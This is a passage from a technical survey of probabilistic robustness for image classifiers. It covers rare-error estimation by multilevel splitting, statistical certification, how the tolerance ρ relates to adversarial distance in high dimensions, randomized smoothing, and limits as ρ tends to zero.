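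Most of the saving is on images that fail. A valid test that relies only on independent draws needs at least as many draws to pass an image as the zero-failure rule does. With fewer draws, an image with q just above ρ would produce an error-free run, and so pass, with probability greater than α.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies this kind of threshold test to networks. The user chooses a set of inputs, a property and a threshold θ, and the method checks whether the share of inputs with the property is above or below θ. Its soundness guarantee is statistical. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network can be any deterministic function, or a randomized one whose runs don't depend on earlier runs. Zhao describes the method as plain sampling with Chernoff bounds, which limit the probability that a sample average is far from the true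 average.

PROA, a 2022 method that Zhao also covers, extends testing to changes such as rotation and translation. It uses an adaptive form of Hoeffding's inequality, which stays valid if the tester checks after every draw. Under the ordinary form, the probability that q exceeds the observed fraction by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). This bound works poorly for small tolerances. With no errors and ρ = 0.01, it needs 14,979 draws for 95% confidence, 50 times as many as the exact binomial bound. The required number of draws grows as 1/ρ², compared with 1/ρ for the exact bound, and the adaptive form is somewhat looser still.

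### When errors are very rare

Plain sampling wastes nearly all its draws when q is 10^-10. It also throws away useful information, because it records a near miss and a confident correct answer in the same way. Webb and colleagues use the near misses. They give each perturbation a score, the largest output for any other label minus the output for the reference label, so an error means a score of zero or more. Their reference is the label that the classifier gives to the unperturbed input. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, then works as follows:

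1. Draw N perturbations from the sampling distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth reach. About a tenth of the probability lies above it.
3. Discard the other perturbations and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps. With uniform noise, reject any step that leaves the perturbation set or lowers the score below the level. The copies spread out over the region above the level.
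5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions together.

If there are six rounds of one tenth and 40% of the final set are errors, the estimate is 0.1^6 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^-7.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/q. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, as in one of their experiments, the example takes about 60 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need 250 million, about four times as many, for a standard error of 10%. At q = 10^-20, the comparison is about 200 million runs against 10^22.

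Webb and colleagues first tried this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 properties of the network, 172 of which had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and correctly returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found none for 8 of the properties where they were rarest. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

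The estimates also matched plain sampling on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 wherever errors were common enough to compare the two. The CIFAR-100 network had about two million parameters, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an hour. Images with more pixels needed longer random walks. On MNIST, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while CIFAR-10 needed more steps.

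Another experiment tracked the robustness of an MNIST network as it was trained to be provably robust at radii up to 0.1. Robustness at radius 0.2 improved, but at radius 0.3 it began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. Formal certificates could not show these changes because computing them at those radii exhausted the GPU's memory.

Splitting gives a biased estimate if the random walks are too short, because the copies stay near their ancestors. Keeping the top quarter or half at each level instead of the top tenth also introduced bias, while changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. The method also relies on scores rising towards errors, so the copies can easily miss an isolated pocket of errors surrounded by low scores. Repeated runs can agree even when they all miss it.

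A nonzero estimate proves that an error exists, because the method has found one, but an estimate of zero is weaker evidence that there are none. If q is exactly zero, the levels never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a cutoff, which was about 10^-109 in the training experiment. They give no confidence level for concluding that q is below the cutoff.

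The "Last Particle" method in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) keeps N perturbations, often just two. Each iteration removes the perturbation with the lowest score and makes that score the new level. It then replaces the removed perturbation with a copy of a remaining one and moves the copy by t random steps that stay above the level. If every replacement were an independent draw from the region above the level, each iteration would shrink the remaining probability by a random factor with a known distribution.

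The tester chooses a critical probability, which serves as ρ, and a false-certificate rate α. These determine a maximum number of iterations m, and the input passes if the test completes m iterations without finding an error. For a critical probability of 10^-30, α = 0.01 and N = 2, m is 167. On average, 167 iterations shrink the probability to about 10^-36, and the margin below 10^-30 makes it less likely that an input passes by luck. At 50 steps per iteration, the test needs fewer than 10,000 runs of the network.

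With two perturbations, this method works as a test, but its probability estimate is too inaccurate to be useful. Each iteration halves the running estimate. If the true probability is 10^-30, a typical run takes about 138 iterations to reach an error, so the reported estimate would be near 10^-42. A larger N makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation.

The false-certificate rate is exact only in the limit of infinitely long random walks. Tit and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with t under a condition on the steps, but a tester can't determine from this whether t = 40 is enough for a particular network. Their comparison on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, gives some reason for caution. Across 225 combinations of network and property, Last Particle certified all 107 that a complete formal verifier had certified,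 but also 9 that the verifier had rejected. Tit and colleagues say this happened because the critical probability, 10^-50, was not low enough. That could be right, but the walks may instead have failed to reach the errors, and the agreement of all 10 repeated runs doesn't rule this out.

They also tested 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, with a critical probability of 10^-15. At radius 0.02, a ResNet-50 passed on 81% of its images, and each image took an average of 1,537 network runs and 34 seconds. At radius 0.06, it passed on 59%. Plain sampling would have needed about 3 × 10^15 error-free draws per image for 95% confidence.

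Unlike the earlier methods, later estimators use the network's gradients. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses them to guide the random moves. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, run an adversarial attack first, draw more perturbations from the vulnerable regions it finds, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. If the attack misses a region of errors, the estimate may leave out most of that region's probability.

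### Bounds from the network's structure

A tester with access to the weights can sometimes bound q without drawing any perturbations. PROVEN, which Zhao describes as the first method of this kind, starts from a technique in worst-case verification that encloses a network's output between two linear functions over the whole perturbation set. In Webb and colleagues' terms, suppose the score of every perturbation δ is at most a·δ − c, where a is a vector of coefficients and c is a positive margin. An error then requires a·δ ≥ c. If the components of δ are independent, have mean zero and lie between −ε and ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

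q ≤ exp( −c² / (2 · ε² · ‖a‖²) )

where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. With more than two labels, one can do this for each wrong label and add the bounds.

For the classifier of 3s and 7s, with 784 weights of equal magnitude m, a worst-case proof that rules out every error requires a margin of 784 × m × ε. Showing that q is at most 10^-6 requires only about 147 × m × ε, less than a fifth as much. This result needs no confidence level because it doesn't rely on random samples. But the linear functions become looser in deeper networks and at larger radii, so a bound of 0.3 may reflect only their looseness, not a high error rate. The derivation also fails if the noise in different pixels is correlated.

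Other methods aim for both a lower and an upper bound. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into regions and look for ones that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the probability of a correct output, and one minus the total for the unsafe regions is an upper bound. They refine the more probable regions first and sample near the safety boundary to decide where to cut. The sampling affects only the cuts, so the final range is guaranteed to contain the true probability. *BaB-prob* (2025) also splits the problem, but by the inputs to the network's activation functions.

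*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many inputs to a binarized network have a given property. The estimate is within a chosen error of the true count with a chosen probability, so unlike the bounds above, it can occasionally be wrong. *Efficient Estimation of Average-Case Robustness* (2023) replaces sampling with analytical formulas for the misclassification rate. It handles many labels at once, but its results are estimates, not bounds, so they cannot certify that an input meets a tolerance.

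### From one input to a population

A deployed classifier will meet inputs that are not in the test set. If the test inputs are independent draws from the population, the share that pass can support a claim about it. Let P be the probability that a random input passes a test with false-pass rate α, and s the share of the population that truly meets the tolerance. At most a fraction α of the other inputs pass, so P ≤ s + α(1 − s), which rearranges to

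s ≥ (P − α) / (1 − α)

If 9,000 of 10,000 test images pass at α = 0.05, the 95% lower bound on P is about 0.895 and s is at least 0.889. Lowering α to 0.001 raises the number of error-free draws required from 299 to 688. If 9,000 images still pass, the lower bound on s rises to almost 0.895.

Mu and Lim derive a similar bound but divide by 1 + α because of a sign error in an intermediate step. Their bound is still valid but looser. They then multiply it by 1 − ρ to get a lower bound on average probabilistic robustness. With their default of 0.1 for both ρ and α, this lower bound can't exceed 0.74, or 0.90 with the sign corrected. They report a bound above 90.6% for one CIFAR-10 network, which must therefore come from smaller values of ρ and α. They do show that smaller values raise the bound. They also use the observed share of passing images as P, which ignores the uncertainty from testing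 only 10,000 images.

Average accuracy can be estimated without testing each input against a tolerance. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) reports that one random perturbation per input is often accurate enough, because a few non-robust inputs contribute most of the average error. With 10,000 images, one draw each and 236 errors, the estimated average is 97.64%, with a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. One draw per input is not enough for ProbAcc, because it cannot show whether q is above or below 0.01.

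Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) certify a different property of the population in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*. For each sampled input, they record the classifier's confidence in its prediction and use an attack or a formal verifier to find the distance to the nearest input with a different label. They want to show that few inputs with confidence of at least κ have a label change closer than a distance r. (They write ρ for this distance and ε for a probability.) They tolerate failures on a few inputs, but the check around each input is still worst-case. Their theory allows other local checks, so a tester could in principle use one based on q instead.

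The proof needs a sample large enough to hit, with high probability, every region of the form "confidence at least κ, distance below r" whose probability is at least some small value. A sample that hits all of these regions is called an ε-net. If an ε-net contains no inputs from a region of this form, that region's probability must be below the small value. Only two numbers, confidence and distance, describe each input, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or labels, or on the size of the network.

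With PGD as the attack, Blohm and colleagues set the small probability to 10^-4 and considered confidence levels that at least 1% of inputs reach. The share of violations among those inputs is then at most 10^-4 / 0.01 = 1%. Testing this at 99% confidence took 989,534 images. With a formal verifier, they accepted a bound of 5%, which took 31,635 images. For a single pair of r and κ chosen in advance, the zero-failure rule would need about 53,000 images instead of 989,534. The larger sample covers all pairs at once, so the tester can choose r and κ after seeing the data.

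They ran 230 trials on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. In 211 trials the guarantee held on unseen test images at every confidence level it covered, and the violations in the other 19 were slight. Average running times ranged from 12 seconds to about five hours. In the trials that used PGD, the guarantee covers only the distance at which PGD finds an error.

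A more serious weakness is the source of the images. The theorem requires independent draws from the true data distribution, but Blohm and colleagues did not have a million fresh MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, so they added Gaussian noise to validation images. They prove a version of the guarantee for samples from a different distribution. It depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A distance of 0.001 raises the 1% bound to 12%, and at 0.005 the bound exceeds 100%. Noisy copies of a few thousand images are almost certainly further than that from the true distribution. The 211 successful trials are therefore good evidence that the method works on these datasets, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

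## How small ρ must be to constrain an attacker

A classifier that meets the tolerance errs on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations, but an attacker needs only one error, so security depends on the distance from the input to the nearest error. The relation between the fraction and this distance depends on the shape of the decision boundary, and for a flat boundary one can calculate either from the other.

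### A flat boundary in a Euclidean ball

Suppose that the classifier labels x correctly, the sampling distribution is uniform over a Euclidean ball of radius ε, and a flat boundary lies at a distance t from x, with t less than ε. Every perturbation that crosses the boundary causes an error. These perturbations form a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut removes from a ball, so the local error probability q is the cap's share of the volume:

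q = ½ · I( 1 − t²/ε² ; (d + 1)/2, ½ )

Here d is the number of values in the input and I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which most statistical software includes. A rougher bound shows why q falls so fast. The cap fits inside half of a smaller ball, which has radius √(ε² − t²) and is centered on the cap's flat face. The volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so

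q ≤ ½ · (1 − t²/ε²)^(d/2)

At t = ε/2, the smaller ball still has 87% of the original radius, but 0.87 to the power 3,072 is practically zero.

The table gives the distance t at which q equals ρ, for the image sizes of three common datasets. If the boundary is flat, an input that meets the tolerance is at least a distance t from it.

| ρ | MNIST, d = 784 | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | ImageNet, d = 150,528 |
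|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.046ε | 0.023ε | 0.0033ε |
| 0.01 | 0.083ε | 0.042ε | 0.0060ε |
| 0.001 | 0.11ε | 0.056ε | 0.0080ε |
| 10^-6 | 0.17ε | 0.086ε | 0.012ε |
| 10^-9 | 0.21ε | 0.11ε | 0.015ε |
| 10^-30 | 0.39ε | 0.20ε | 0.030ε |
| 10^-194 | 0.82ε | 0.50ε | 0.077ε |

A CIFAR-10 image can pass at ρ = 0.01 even if an attacker can change its label by moving it only 4.2% of the radius. Ruling out errors within half the radius requires a ρ near 10^-194, and ruling them out within 90% of the radius requires one near 10^-1110. The Last Particle test works for ρ as small as 10^-30, which rules out errors only within a fifth of the radius.

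The distances are small because a random perturbation in 3,072 dimensions is almost always nearly ε long but points in no particular direction. Its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only about ε/√d, or 0.018ε. For moderate values of ρ, this gives a convenient approximation:

t ≈ ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Under the approximation, a test at ρ = 0.01 therefore needs noise about 24 times as large as the attack it is meant to rule out. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved a lower bound on this ratio for linear classifiers, √d / √(2 ln(2/ρ)), which is 17 here.

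In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the chance of a random error is exponentially small in d for a flat boundary, then looked for the same effect in real networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, trained a network on each and attacked every image. Around each image where the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with 2, 5 and 10 times the radius of the smallest successful attack. In the median problem, the attack worked on about 90% of test images. The random draws found at least one error on 0.17% of those images at twice the attack's size, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times.

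The last figure is much higher than a flat boundary predicts. With the boundary at 0.1ε, q is about 1.4 × 10^-8, so 2,000 draws should find an error on roughly one image in 36,000. The attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary, or the boundaries may bend towards the images. If the boundary were at 0.06ε, 2,000 draws would find an error more than half the time. On ImageNet, where d is 49 times larger, draws at ten times the attack's size found errors on only 1.4% and 2.5% of attackable images for two standard networks.

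### The ℓ∞ ball

Most image experiments use the ℓ∞ ball instead. Take a linear score with equal weights of magnitude m, as in the classifier of 3s and 7s, but with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by 3,072 × m × ε. Uniform noise changes each value with a standard deviation of ε/√3, so the shift in the score has a standard deviation of m × ε × √(3,072/3) = 32 × m × ε. The 99th percentile of this shift is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 74 × m × ε. The attacker can therefore move the score about 41 times as far as the 99th percentile of random perturbations.

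If an input barely passes at ρ = 0.01, an attacker can cause an error with a perturbation of 2.4% of ε. For ε = 8/255, that is about a fifth of one brightness step. Even at ρ = 10^-9, the attacker can move the score 16 times as far as the noise does. To guarantee a margin of half the worst-case shift, ρ would have to be near 10^-547.

These figures depend on the weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives the general rule for linear classifiers. For the ℓ∞ ball, the noise radius that causes errors, divided by the attack radius, is proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Equal weights give the largest value, √d. Weights that point in a random direction give about 0.8√d, which lowers the factor of 41 to 33.

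If only one pixel value has a nonzero weight, the ratio is 1 and the advantage almost disappears. The score is then uniform between −mε and mε, so if the classifier passes at ρ = 0.01, the boundary is at least 0.98ε away. An ordinary tolerance therefore does constrain an attacker in this case. The same is true for perturbation sets with a single parameter, such as the angle of a small rotation, provided the errors begin at some angle and continue to the end of the range.

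### Curved boundaries

Without any assumption about the boundary's shape, no positive ρ guarantees a minimum distance between x and the nearest error. Suppose the errors around a CIFAR-10 image x fill a ball of radius ε/2 that almost touches x. An attacker then needs only a tiny change, even though the errors make up just 2^-3072 of the perturbation set, or about 10^-925. Conversely, if the classifier is right everywhere within 0.99ε of x and wrong beyond that, an attacker needs nearly the full radius, but almost every random perturbation causes an error because almost all are longer than 0.99ε.

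A boundary doesn't have to be very curved for this to matter. A random perturbation moves an input nearly ε parallel to the boundary but only about ε/√d towards it. Over that parallel distance, a boundary that curves equally in all directions with radius R departs from a flat one by roughly ε²/(2R). This departure equals the movement towards the boundary when R is ε√d/2, or about 28ε for CIFAR-10.

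Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d gap remains, up to constant factors, if the boundary is flat enough. For purely random directions, their condition requires the radius of curvature to be more than 5d times the distance from the input to the boundary. For CIFAR-10, that is over 15,000 times the distance, and the theorem's other constants make the condition even stricter. They did not verify this condition for deep networks, but two-dimensional slices of the networks' boundaries looked nearly flat except where three labels met.

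They also tested the prediction on attackers who can search only a random subspace with m dimensions. For a flat boundary, the nearest error in such a subspace should be about √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest error overall, or ten times as far when m is 1% of d. The measured averages at that size, for four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, were between 10.4 and 11.0 times. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can therefore still find errors much closer than random noise does.

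Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared error rates in Gaussian noise with the distance from an image to the nearest error. For a linear classifier and noise with standard deviation σ in each value, an error rate of q means that the decision boundary is exactly σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − q) from the image. With σ = 0.1 and q = 0.01, this distance is 0.23, while the typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has length 5.54. For each test image, they found the σ that caused 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, the distance they found was close to the linear prediction.

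Adversarial training produced the largest departure from the flat-boundary prediction, and errors were further away than the noise results implied, which is the safer direction. The departure was especially clear in an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small ℓ∞ attacks but had an accuracy of 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold its inputs. The flat-boundary table is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary image networks, but a poor one for networks whose training has deliberately reshaped the boundary.

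Ford and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any shape of decision boundary. If Gaussian noise around x causes errors with probability q below 1/2, at least half of the noisy copies of x are within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − q) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which is the exact statement for Gaussian noise of concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to put most of their probability close to any set that isn't extremely improbable.

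If σ = ε/√d, the noise vectors are typically about ε long, and the limit matches the approximation for t. With q = 0.01, half of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are within 0.042ε of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. The original image x may be closer to an error or further away. But a deployed camera supplies noisy images, so an attacker who can alter them afterwards would start from one of the noisy copies.

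Other work applies concentration to the distribution of the inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) links any model's error rate on a synthetic dataset of spheres to the average distance to the nearest error. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove more generally that any classifier with a constant error rate is vulnerable if its inputs come from a concentrated distribution. They leave open whether natural images come from such a distribution. The argument about noise around one input avoids that question because the tester chooses the noise.

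### Is robustness free in high dimensions?

Robey and colleagues present the effect of dimension as an advantage. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns two classes with Gaussian inputs. The label y is +1 with probability π and −1 otherwise, and x has mean yμ and variance 1 in every direction. Perturbations are uniform in a Euclidean ball with radius ε smaller than ‖μ‖. Write b for ln((1 − π)/π), which is zero when the classes are equally common, and v for the distance at which a spherical cap has a share ρ of the ball. For ρ between 0 and 1/2, the linear classifier with the lowest probabilistic risk is

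h(x) = sign( (x · μ) · max(0, 1 − v/‖μ‖) − b/2 )

The derivation again uses a flat boundary, so an input meets the tolerance if it is on the correct side and at least v from the boundary. Requiring this margin is equivalent to moving each class mean a distance v towards the other and requiring only a correct label. The best classifier is therefore the one with the lowest standard risk for the moved means. The formula gives the Bayes classifier at ρ = 1/2, where v is zero, and the best classifier against an attacker at ρ = 0, where v equals ε.

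The second part of the proposition compares the lowest probabilistic risk for a linear classifier with the standard risk of the Bayes classifier. For any fixed positive ρ up to 1/2, the gap is of order 1/√d and vanishes as d grows, but at ρ = 0 it stays constant. Robey and colleagues call this a "phase transition" at ρ = 0 and a blessing of high dimensions, and they find the same rates for linear regression. This seems to imply that in high dimensions a classifier can resist 99.9% of perturbations with almost no increase in risk, and that the increase becomes significant only when it must also resist the last 0.1%.

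The mathematics is right, but with ε fixed, v is approximately ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d, so the required margin shrinks to zero as d grows. For example, if the classes are equally common, ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 1, the Bayes classifier's standard risk is 2.28% in any dimension.

| d | Required margin v at ρ = 0.01 | Probabilistic risk at ρ = 0.01 | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 3.83% | 15.87% |
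| 3,072 | 0.042 | 2.51% | 15.87% |
| 150,528 | 0.0060 | 2.31% | 15.87% |

The probabilistic risk approaches the standard risk, but an attacker succeeds just as often as before. Each row describes the same decision rule. When b = 0, the formula reduces to the sign of x · μ for every ρ, including zero, so the classifier that is best against an attacker also has the best clean accuracy. The constant gap of 13.6 percentage points at ρ = 0 is therefore the difference between two measures of one classifier, not a loss of clean accuracy. With unequal classes, the boundary moves as ρ changes, and there can be a real loss of clean accuracy.

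The result also depends on keeping ε fixed. If each input value has noise of a fixed size, as camera pixels roughly do, the length of the noise vector grows like √d. Then v stays constant, and so does the gap if ‖μ‖ is fixed and larger than v. As for the phase transition, it appears only when d goes to infinity before ρ goes to zero. At any fixed d, v rises continuously to ε as ρ falls, although for CIFAR-10 it is only halfway there at 10^-194. (Bungert and colleagues analyze the limit of small ρ for general classifiers.)

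Robustness with a fixed tolerance ρ is easy to achieve in high dimensions mainly because it is a weak requirement. The guarantee constrains an attacker less as the dimension d grows, which helps explain how a trained network can have high ProbAcc but almost no adversarial accuracy.

### Turning noise into a worst-case guarantee

Randomized smoothing also measures how often a classifier errs under noise, but it guarantees robustness to every attack up to a certain size by replacing the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the effect as smoothing out jagged regions of the original decision boundary.

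Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible radius. If f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, then g's label is the same everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

With two labels, R simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof shows that when an attacker shifts the input by a distance s, the f that loses the most votes, among all those consistent with p_A, is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. This classifier still gives the original label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), which is more than 1/2 as long as s is less than R. Because it is the worst case, the guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape.

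For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The typical noise vector has length 27.7, so R is 4.2% of that length, the same percentage as in the flat-boundary table at ρ = 0.01. For f, that percentage depended on the boundary being flat. A ball of errors next to x could make f fail after a tiny change, but too few noisy samples would fall in it to change g's label.

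The guarantee requires noise many times larger than the attack, and f has to remain accurate under that noise. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on noisy images and certified correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with a standard accuracy of 44%. Because p_A has to be estimated from samples, each prediction needs many runs of f, and the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. Even if f makes no errors on 100,000 samples, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence.

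Gaussian smoothing also certifies Euclidean balls, which give weak ℓ∞ guarantees in high dimensions. A Euclidean radius of 1.16 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.16/√3,072, or about 5/255.

Sutton and colleagues argue that methods based on random noise need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This is true if the noise is a fixed multiple of the attack's size, as in their experiments, because errors then become too rare to observe. Smoothing instead keeps σ fixed, so the length of the noise vector grows like √d, and the formula for R does not contain d. On ImageNet, the noise vector for σ = 0.5 typically has length 194, and p_A = 0.99 still gives a radius of 1.16.

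## What happens in theory as ρ tends to zero

Lowering the tolerance makes the definition stricter, and for a fixed classifier, probabilistic robustness almost becomes worst-case robustness as ρ tends to zero. If the local error probability q at an input is positive, the threshold loss is 1 once ρ drops below q, as it is against an attacker. If q is zero, the threshold loss stays at 0 for every ρ. The probabilistic risk therefore rises to the share of inputs with q > 0.

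For a general loss, the limit is the essential supremum, the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability zero. Adversarial risk uses the ordinary supremum, the smallest value that the loss doesn't exceed for any perturbation, which is the maximum if there is one. The essential supremum is at most the supremum and can be smaller, because it ignores any set of perturbations with total probability zero.

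### A classifier with one wrong point

Suppose the noise is uniform and a classifier labels everything near x correctly except for a single point z. Then q = 0, although an attacker can simply choose z. The limit also depends on whether one uses the original loss or the repaired one, which counts a wrong label at x itself as an error:

| Position of the wrong point z | Original loss as ρ → 0 | Repaired loss as ρ → 0 | Worst-case loss |
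|---|---|---|---|
| At x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Elsewhere in the ε-ball | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside the ε-ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bungert and colleagues prove that if the noise never leaves the ε-ball, then for every classifier the original limit is at most the repaired limit, which is at most the adversarial risk.

Isolated wrong points rarely matter in practice. A neural network computes continuous scores, so if a wrong label has a strictly higher score at z, it also has a higher score in some small region around z, and uniform noise hits that region with positive probability. The only exception is an exact tie, and even ties don't matter for digital images, because the perturbation set is finite and the essential supremum equals the supremum. With ε = 8/255 and changes in whole brightness steps, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change in 17 ways. A single perturbation therefore has a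 probability of only about 10^-3780, and ρ may have to be smaller than that before the two losses agree.

The distinction matters more in proofs. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, study adversarial training with the true supremum and use the essential supremum as an intermediate step. Under mild conditions, one can change a classifier's labels on a set of probability zero so that its worst-case loss no longer exceeds the essential supremum of its loss. In the example, this means correcting the label at z. The lowest achievable risk is therefore the same under either supremum, even though a particular classifier's risk can differ between the two. Robey and colleagues also mention this equality, provided the set of available classifiers is rich enough.

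### Why the best classifiers need a separate argument

Training can produce a different classifier for each ρ, and convergence for every fixed classifier doesn't guarantee that the best ones converge. For example, the function f_n that equals 0 at 1/n and 1 everywhere else on the number line has a minimum of 0 for every n. But the position of that minimum moves with n, so at any fixed x, f_n(x) is 1 for all large n. The limit is therefore a constant function with a minimum of 1. A sequence of classifiers could behave similarly by making its errors in ever smaller regions as ρ falls.

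Γ-convergence (gamma-convergence) is a notion of convergence that handles moving minima. Write F_ρ for the risk at tolerance ρ and F for the proposed limit. F_ρ Γ-converges to F if two conditions hold:

- Whenever classifiers A_ρ converge to A as ρ tends to zero, the risks F_ρ(A_ρ) do not end up below F(A).
- Every A is the limit of some classifiers A_ρ whose risks F_ρ(A_ρ) do not end up above F(A).

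In the number-line example, the Γ-limit is 0 at x = 0 and 1 elsewhere, because the points 1/n approach 0. Its minimum is 0, which is also the limit of the minima. In general, if F_ρ Γ-converges to F and every sequence of candidates has a convergent subsequence, the minimum of F_ρ converges to the minimum of F, and any limit of minimizers of F_ρ minimizes F.

Bungert and colleagues prove Γ-convergence for the capped loss, min(q/ρ, 1), with two labels and in both the original and the repaired form. The limit is the risk at ρ = 0, where an input has loss 1 if q > 0. The second condition holds with A_ρ = A for every ρ, since the capped loss never exceeds its limit. For the first, fix a tolerance λ > 0. Once ρ is below λ, the capped loss at ρ is at least the capped loss at λ, which is continuous in q. The limiting risk of the sets A_ρ is therefore at least the capped risk of A at λ, and letting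 λ tend to zero gives the result.

### The lowest risk converges

The same authors then show that the lowest capped risk converges to the lowest adversarial risk. The classifier can be any measurable one, and the sampling distribution has to satisfy three conditions at every input x in the support of the data:

- The noise never produces a point outside the ε-ball around x.
- Every open region inside the ball has positive probability.
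- If a set inside the ball has probability zero under the noise around x, it also has probability zero under the noise around every other input.

Uniform noise on the ball satisfies all three conditions. Noise that moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, fails the second condition because it samples only the corners of the ℓ∞ ball and misses errors inside it.

A contrived example shows why the third condition is needed. Suppose two inputs with different labels have overlapping balls. Around the first, the noise lands only on points with rational coordinates, with positive probability in every open region. Around the second, the noise is uniform, so it lands on those points with probability zero. A classifier can then give the rational points the first input's label and all other points the second's. Its error probability is zero under each input's noise, but an attacker can still find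 errors in both balls.

These results use open balls, so a perturbation must be strictly smaller than ε. Bungert and colleagues cite a proof that open and closed balls give the same lowest adversarial risk for all but countably many values of ε.

The theorems are about the capped loss, not the threshold loss that defines probabilistic robustness. For the lowest risk, however, a short inequality carries the result over. For any ρ between 0 and 1,

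min( q/√ρ, 1 ) ≤ (threshold loss at ρ) + √ρ

If q > ρ, the threshold loss is 1 and the left side is at most 1. If q ≤ ρ, the left side is at most ρ/√ρ, which is √ρ. Averaging over inputs shows that the lowest threshold risk at ρ is at least the lowest capped risk at √ρ, minus √ρ. It is also at most the lowest adversarial risk, since the threshold loss never exceeds the worst-case loss. Both bounds converge to the lowest adversarial risk, so the lowest threshold risk does too. (Strictly, this is the greatest lower bound on the threshold risk, because a best classifier might not exist.)

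The two losses can approach the limit in quite different ways. In the earlier example, two equally common points have different labels, and their balls overlap in 20% of their volume. An attacker can always cause an error at one of them, so the lowest adversarial risk is 0.5.

| ρ | Lowest threshold risk | Lowest capped risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

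The threshold risk is zero as long as the classifier can split the overlap so that each point has q ≤ ρ. It jumps to 0.5 when ρ falls below 0.1. The capped risk is lowest when one label gets the whole overlap, and it rises gradually as ρ falls to 0.2. In high dimensions, the threshold risk can jump at a much smaller ρ, such as about 10^-194 for two CIFAR-10 images a Euclidean distance ε apart, with uniform noise in a Euclidean ball.

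### Three points on a line

A classifier can have nearly the lowest risk without resembling an adversarially optimal one. Bungert and colleagues construct an example from three points on a line. With ε = 1 and suitable positions, it looks like this:

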